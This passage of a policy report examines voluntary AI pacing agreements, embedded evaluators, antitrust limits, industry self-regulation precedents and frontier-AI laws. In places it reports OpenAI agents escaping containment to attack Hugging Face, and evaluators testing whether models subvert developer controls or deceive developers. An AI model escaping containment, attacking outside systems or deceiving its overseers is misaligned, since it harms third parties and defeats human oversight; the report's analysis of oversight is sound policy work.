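The Accord required little new. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. For example, top labs had safeguards against cyberattacks, although OpenAI's had failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face. The external checks and the board committee could still be useful because they let people who aren't responsible for a training run question it.

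According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that wants no further rules can point to the Accord as a reason to wait, so signing it may have weakened the case for the stricter coordination Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier.

Most of the public evidence that companies are carrying out the Accord concerns the third layer. Anthropic cited the Accord in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) when it gave METR staff access in October. OpenAI cited it for its own programme in November. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December a White House body gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Trump had also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee. The companies' regular meetings have produced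 no publicly known joint limit on pace.

### When would an agreement hold?

An agreement without a legal penalty can still hold if the companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can lose its rivals' future cooperation.

In the earlier two-company game, each company gets 8 points if both hold back and 4 if both race, and one that races alone gets 10. If the companies play it over many periods, each could promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race from then on if it catches the other cheating. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning works for any numbers in the same order:

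1. A company that keeps the deal gets 8 in every period.
2. A company that cheats gets 10 in each of the *k* periods before its rival finds out. It then gets 4 in every later period, because both are racing.
3. Companies care less about later points. A point in the next period is worth *d* points now, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor.
4. Cheating therefore gains 2 points a period at first and loses 4 points a period afterwards. Adding up all the periods, the losses are at least as large as the gains if

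*d^k ≥ (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 4) = 1/3*

If *d* is 0.9 and a company can cheat for four periods before its rival finds out, *d^k* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is well above one third, so the agreement holds.

Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance in each period that the contest ends, perhaps because one company has won for good. A company that expects this has less to fear from later punishment, and its discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Since 0.72⁴ is about 0.27, the company does better by cheating, and the agreement fails.

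Faster detection can rescue it. A larger prize for racing alone, which is likely if each model helps to build the next one, makes it harder to sustain:

| Situation | *d* | Periods until detection | *d^k* | Minimum needed | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 20% chance that the contest ends | 0.72 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.33 | No |
| The same, with faster detection | 0.72 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | Yes |
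| Racing alone pays 20 instead of 10 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | No |
| The same, with faster detection | 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | Yes |

If racing alone has a payoff of 20 and the contest might also end, the agreement fails even if the rival discovers cheating after one period, because 0.72 is below 0.75. The companies would then need an outside penalty, such as a fine. Recursive self-improvement could create this situation by making a lead more valuable and bringing the end of the contest closer. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if companies make it early.

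The model leaves out some difficulties. In it, neither company gets anything more once the contest ends, whereas in reality the cheater would be more likely to have won. Detection is also never wrong in the model, but a real company might mistake a rival's clever new training method for cheating and start racing. Racing for only a few periods in response would make such mistakes less harmful, but would also deter cheating less.

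### Can evaluators detect cheating?

Embedded evaluators are meant to reveal broken promises sooner. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release, which tells them little about how fast a company is working or what it does with models it hasn't released. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

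Anthropic's programme began first. On October 15 it announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove evidence, as it did from METR's November assessment.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. That would pay for far more staff than METR has, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them independently.

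In September, OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessors, which included time to fix any problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would be a bad rule for a breach of a pacing agreement, which rivals need to know about quickly.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

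| Evaluator | Work | Would it reveal that a company was going too fast? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | An 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research, followed by embedded staff | Yes, if the change was large |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and a proposed test of its monitoring | Only by chance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls; six people for four months | Only by chance |
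| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests; six weeks | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Only by chance |

OpenAI's assessors could find serious safety problems, but none of them is assigned to measure how fast the company is developing AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to limit their pace, OpenAI would have to expand its assessment programme before anyone could check whether it was complying.

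The restrictions have also disappointed some safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report secret training probably wouldn't do so on those terms.

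OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the Accord but not Altman's promise of September 12. He still welcomed it, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to. His reading seems right, because the Accord required only an independent evaluator, while an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not see internal messages would not have normal access.

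The assessors won the right to explain what they couldn't see. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to describe such limits essential. Rivals in a pacing agreement could treat a refusal as a warning sign without learning any trade secrets.

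A harsher criticism is that evaluators such as METR are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people in the industry, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor and can only report what it finds.

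Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority, though METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its July models suggests more independence than those ties would imply. An agreement between rivals needs evaluators whose reports the rivals believe, but they don't need the power to give orders, because the rivals would punish violations. The rivals would be more likely to believe the reports if a common fund paid the evaluators and each company helped choose them.

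Speed is still hard to measure. If one period in the model is a month, METR's 11-week study would be just quick enough to sustain an agreement that fails when detection takes four months. But its estimate of Anthropic's speed was too imprecise to reveal moderate cheating. Evaluators could more easily check a limit on something they can count, such as the computing power in a training run or the number of days before a company uses a new model for research. Companies would still find ways to make faster progress within such a limit.

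### What does competition law allow?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. It aims to make companies compete on quality and price, which puts it in tension with any agreement to slow down. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", based on whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

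The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The table gives a rough guide.

| Conduct | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask the government for a speed limit | Low, because the law generally protects lobbying |
| Companies warn each other about security flaws or dangerous model behaviour | Low, if they don't share prices or product plans |
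| Companies write common safety tests | Usually low, if the process is open and each company makes its own release decisions |
| Companies agree to cap training or delay releases | High, because this resembles competitors agreeing to limit output |
| Companies agree on prices or divide up customers | Illegal, whatever safety reason they give |

Companies already cooperate in low-risk ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and publish guidance on safety practices. The Forum would be well suited to writing technical standards for a pacing agreement, but it does not limit how fast its members develop AI.

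A good motive may not make a stricter agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could defend a shared safety test more easily, because it could improve their products and still leave them free to compete.

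By September 21, within days of the September endorsements, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. But companies that lose private antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused, so even a claim that is unlikely to succeed gives their lawyers a reason to discourage talks.

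AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's response is in the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps new competitors out. In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to coordinate until a law arrives, but a broad exemption would cover much more than that purpose requires.

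Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, because an industry-wide slowdown could also let the leading companies spend less on computing without losing customers to one another. They could also write safety standards that only large companies could afford to meet.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought competition authorities lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

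The government could clear an agreement in several ways. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Companies could get one without a new law, but the letter does not stop customers or states from suing, and the department can change its mind. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. An exemption from Congress could offer the most protection, but it would be the slowest to obtain and to correct.

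Narrow clearance makes the most sense. The government could permit one published limit on one kind of training for a fixed period, attend the companies' meetings, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. This would test the companies' sincerity better than Sacks's challenge did, because it would remove their legal excuse for not agreeing, yet would not give them a general licence to cooperate. But it would not make them keep the agreement unless the government attached a penalty.

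### Companies outside the deal

Even a lawful agreement that every member kept could fail because of companies that never joined. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the Accord, and neither did Safe Superintelligence, Mistral or any Chinese developer. When the leaders slow down, an outsider can keep racing and narrow their lead.

How long the members can slow down before an outsider catches up depends on the size of their lead and how much they slow. Suppose an outsider is six months behind and keeps its current pace, while the members slow to two-thirds of theirs. The outsider gains one month on them every three months, so it catches up after 18 months. If the members slow to half their pace, it catches up after a year. A leak of the members' methods would shorten these times, while a shortage of chips could lengthen them.

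Members could end the agreement once an outsider came within, say, two months of them. In the first example, this would give them a year of slower progress before they resumed racing. They would make eight months' worth of normal progress in that year, so the deal would add only four months for alignment research. That is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, but it could be enough to finish particular safeguards. Members would also need to judge an outsider's progress accurately, even though the evaluators would have no access to its unreleased models.

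Companies that agree to slow down could also try to make it harder for outsiders to race. Nvidia signed the Accord and sells many of the chips that AI developers need, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. If these companies jointly refused to supply a developer that wouldn't slow down, the agreement would be much harder to avoid. But the refusal would look like a group boycott, which courts treat with particular suspicion under antitrust law, and it would give a few very large companies power over who may compete with them. A government could impose the same condition on every buyer by law, but it could not easily enforce that condition on developers in China, whose progress may limit how long American companies are willing to wait.

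## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Industries have policed themselves best when outsiders inspected each company and someone could punish those that fell short. The examples below come from chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and aircraft. None closely resembles AI, but each has a much longer record.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

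Responsible Care's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but they specified procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

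King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports that US factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The rest served as the comparison group. The researchers measured performance as follows:

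1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry.
3. They compared its actual emissions with the prediction, then combined the results for each company's facilities.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

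Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

That doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. In one of the main tests, the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, or already made the easiest cuts. But the study found no sign that the programme made members improve faster than non-members.

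The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group Responsible Care would have looked like a success. Similarly, when an AI company points out that its safety practices have improved since it signed a pledge, that does not show that the pledge caused the improvement.

King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look like careful ones. They also point out that the association worried mainly about the industry's reputation, which it could protect by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

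The industry later strengthened the programme. It replaced the old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules that third parties would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Nuclear power

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because they feared that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the US belongs to INPO. Dues from its 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million.

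INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. INPO's system has several parts:

- **Peer review.** INPO monitors every plant's data and sends a team about every two years. A full review typically involves 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other utilities, who watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies.
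- **Ratings.** INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.
- **Escalation.** If a utility doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its board and eventually suspend its membership.
- **Insurance.** INPO shares its reports with the insurer that the utilities own together, and its evaluations affect what they pay.
- **The regulator.** If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it makes sure that the NRC finds out.

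The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or close a plant. King and Lenox write that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing the process used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Utilities tolerate this partly because INPO keeps its reports confidential, and partly because safer plants earn more. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

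Unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid.

INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which Nieh defends by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This reasoning is risky if that culture depends partly on the NRC.

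### The shadow of the law

Companies often regulate themselves because they expect the government will otherwise do something they would like less. Researchers call this "self-regulation in the shadow of the law."

The threat of a new law works poorly if each company can leave the effort to others. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a company loses 4 points by following a code and every company would lose 50 under a new law. A company that ignores the code saves 4 points, and still avoids losing 50 if enough others comply to prevent the law.

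- In an industry of five companies, one that cheats might raise the chance of a law by 20 percentage points. Its expected loss is 10, so it follows the code.
- In an industry of 180, one that cheats might raise the chance by only half a percentage point. Its expected loss is 0.25, so it cheats. The others reason in the same way, and the industry probably gets the law.

A penalty that targets cheaters can solve the problem in an industry of any size, but it must be much larger when inspectors catch fewer of them. It has to exceed 8 points if inspectors catch half of all cheaters, and 40 points if they catch one in ten.

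*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so. It follows US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The paper tests which of the facilities that made this promise then complied better with the law.

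Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

Regular inspection and specific threats work differently, so the finding about threats need not contradict the idea of a legal shadow. Inspection makes a broken promise likely to be discovered. A company facing a specific threat may promise whatever will make the threat go away. Facilities that volunteered without being threatened may also have been more conscientious to begin with, which an observational study can't completely rule out. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

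The result about poor compliers is discouraging for AI because the developers with the weakest safety records may be the least likely to keep a pledge, and their restraint would matter most in a close race.

### Genetic engineering

The best precedent for a voluntary pause comes from biology. In 1973 researchers inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that such experiments could create dangerous germs, and the National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice.

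On July 26, 1974, Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain genetic experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that they wanted to halt only the most dangerous experiments, so most genetic research could continue. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

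In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines. It had been paused for about seven months.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of precautions according to the danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

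Congress never turned the guidelines into law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were small, and the guidelines included a way to amend them.

This pause was easier than one in AI would be because it was short, it covered specific experiments, and a conference would decide what came next. The scientists also had no customers or shareholders, though they risked losing a race to publish. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes even then, but the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, started only in 1976.

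The NIH guidelines also didn't bind research that companies paid for themselves. Private investors fund nearly all frontier AI development, so the US government could not control it by withholding grants.

### Aircraft

A new type of airliner can't carry passengers in the US until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers, so Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the government's behalf. Delegation uses the people who know the aircraft best and lets the FAA concentrate on the riskiest features. But it gives those employees a conflict of interest, as critics quoted by Good Morning America objected. It also depends on the manufacturer being honest about which features are risky.

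The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases, a faulty sensor led new software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had tried to hide important information from its customers, pilots and the FAA. They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the investigators took as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate.

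Boeing had certified the MAX as a modified version of a 1967 design. The investigators thought this led Boeing's engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition instead of studying its effect on the whole aircraft. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation disagreed that certifying the MAX as a new design would have made it safer.

The FAA's penalties were too small to matter much. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle earlier safety cases, and up to $24 million more if it didn't improve. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion.

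AI companies have similar weaknesses. Everyone who can veto an OpenAI training run works for OpenAI, much as Boeing's own staff checked its designs. Developers also update their models often, and a reviewer who treats each update as minor could miss how much a model has changed overall.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists several features of successful programmes, including pressure from governments or campaign groups and impartial checks on compliance. The table combines these with the conditions suggested by the other cases.

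| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 180 | Yes, 22 | Fairly few laboratories | Yes, one company | Yes, at the frontier |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Outside inspection | No | Yes | Little during the pause | Too little | Partly, with companies' consent |
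| Expulsion or penalty | Only on paper | Yes | Loss of funding, from 1976 | Yes, but small | None in the White House Accord |
| Credible regulator | None enforcing the code | Yes | Yes, as the main funder | Yes, but too deferential | No US agency like the NRC |
| Result | Members improved no faster | Fewer unplanned shutdowns | The pause held | Two fatal crashes | Too early to say |

Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. Six companies signed the Accord, few enough for each to notice what the others do, but several capable developers have not signed.

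AI companies' reputations are less closely linked than those of nuclear utilities. Anthropic distanced itself from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's next model still sold so well that the company had to turn some subscribers away. An AI company may therefore lose little after its own accident and could even gain customers after a rival's.

In the US nuclear power industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every operator against the same standards. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have made outside inspection more common in AI, but the companies decide what the evaluators can see.

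The Accord includes no penalty, and insurance may not provide one either. A poor INPO rating can raise a utility's premiums, but Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers could still charge AI companies more if they protect poorly against ordinary hacking, which might also reduce some of the larger risks.

The US has no AI regulator that can inspect, license and shut down systems as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can with reactors. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, so the threat of regulation is weak. Reports that officials have privately rejected some models suggest that companies still face pressure. But a secret system can't reassure the public or show a company that the government treats its rivals the same way.

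### Where the comparisons fail

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the head of a presidential commission said it might propose a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has listed reasons why its model may not transfer easily. One accident transformed the nuclear industry, and its utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers around the world, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's report for fear of helping others go faster.

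Frontier AI also changes much more quickly than nuclear reactors do. A reactor is largely the same machine from one inspection to the next, but AI developers would release several generations of models between inspections if they were inspected every two years, as INPO does with reactors. Engineers also have a far better understanding of how a reactor can fail than anyone has of how a frontier model might.

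The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is what companies would have to give up under self-regulation. INPO helps plants run more reliably, so its members earn more by following its advice. It has never asked them to produce less electricity so that safety research can catch up. An AI version of INPO could probably improve containment, monitoring and incident reporting, which also benefit the companies, but it would have much more trouble limiting how fast they develop AI.

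Asilomar is the only one of these cases in which people voluntarily stopped work before anyone was hurt. Reforms in the chemical, nuclear power and aviation industries followed Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. Waiting for an accident before reforming is much worse if the first major one could be impossible to recover from, as the leaders of several AI companies fear.

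## What does the law already require of frontier developers?

Frontier developers must publish certain facts about their safety work and report serious incidents, and the largest must also follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Such rules already apply in California and the European Union (EU) and will take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, and none expressly lets an authority stop a training run.

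| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it, from 2028 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
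| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | No, but the Commission can test a model |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
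| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can it stop training? | No | No | No | No express power, but it can order a model off the EU market |

### The state laws

New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their laws from California's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. The company decides what to write about each. California sets no capability threshold of its own and doesn't specify what should happen when a model crosses one.

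The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not a catastrophic risk under this definition, so a company could double its pace of research and have nothing to report.

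The laws also cover models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose a different schedule, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state to agree to it. The public can't request these summaries.

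SB 53's incident rules are narrow. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the best-known AI accident of the year, caused no known injuries and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report it, unless the agents' methods counted as deception of the company.

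A developer that trains a large enough model but earns under $500 million a year must report critical incidents and publish some basic facts at release, but it needs no safety framework. In all three laws, the fines also apply only to large developers. Safe Superintelligence, which still had no product in July 2026, could therefore train a model far above the threshold without publishing a framework. It would have to report a critical incident, but none of the three laws would fine it for not doing so. The revenue test spares start-ups paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger when a company with no sales can raise billions of dollars from investors.

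Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

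The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Even so, an auditor with access to unredacted documents could settle many disputes about broken promises that outsiders can't now.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. Unlike a licence, it can't be refused by the state because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

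Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, including developers based elsewhere. The law firm adds that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What Europe can do

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

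The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require more safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it from the market there. The American state laws above grant no comparable power. But a withdrawal order wouldn't stop a company from training its next model in the United States or from using the withdrawn one there. Losing European sales might slow the company somewhat by leaving it less money for research.

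A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the state laws, because it covers development and the Commission can dispute the company's judgement. However, a company may leave the code and show that it complies in another way, and nobody has yet tested whether the Commission could use the promise to halt a training run.

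### How a promise becomes enforceable

The state laws change the legal status of a company's own framework. For a promise to halt, it works like this:

1. A company writes in its framework that it will halt development at a certain level of danger until it has particular safeguards.
2. Because the law requires it to comply with the framework, the promise becomes a legal duty.
3. If the company continues without the safeguards, the attorney general can sue it for a penalty, even if nobody has been hurt.
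4. If the company also claims to have kept the promise, the false statement is a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

California law makes OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level more than a voluntary commitment. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that a model had reached that level, and OpenAI mostly judges for itself whether one has.

The first public dispute of this kind came in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 made that ambiguity a legal question, but it also gives companies a reason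 to leave their frameworks vague.

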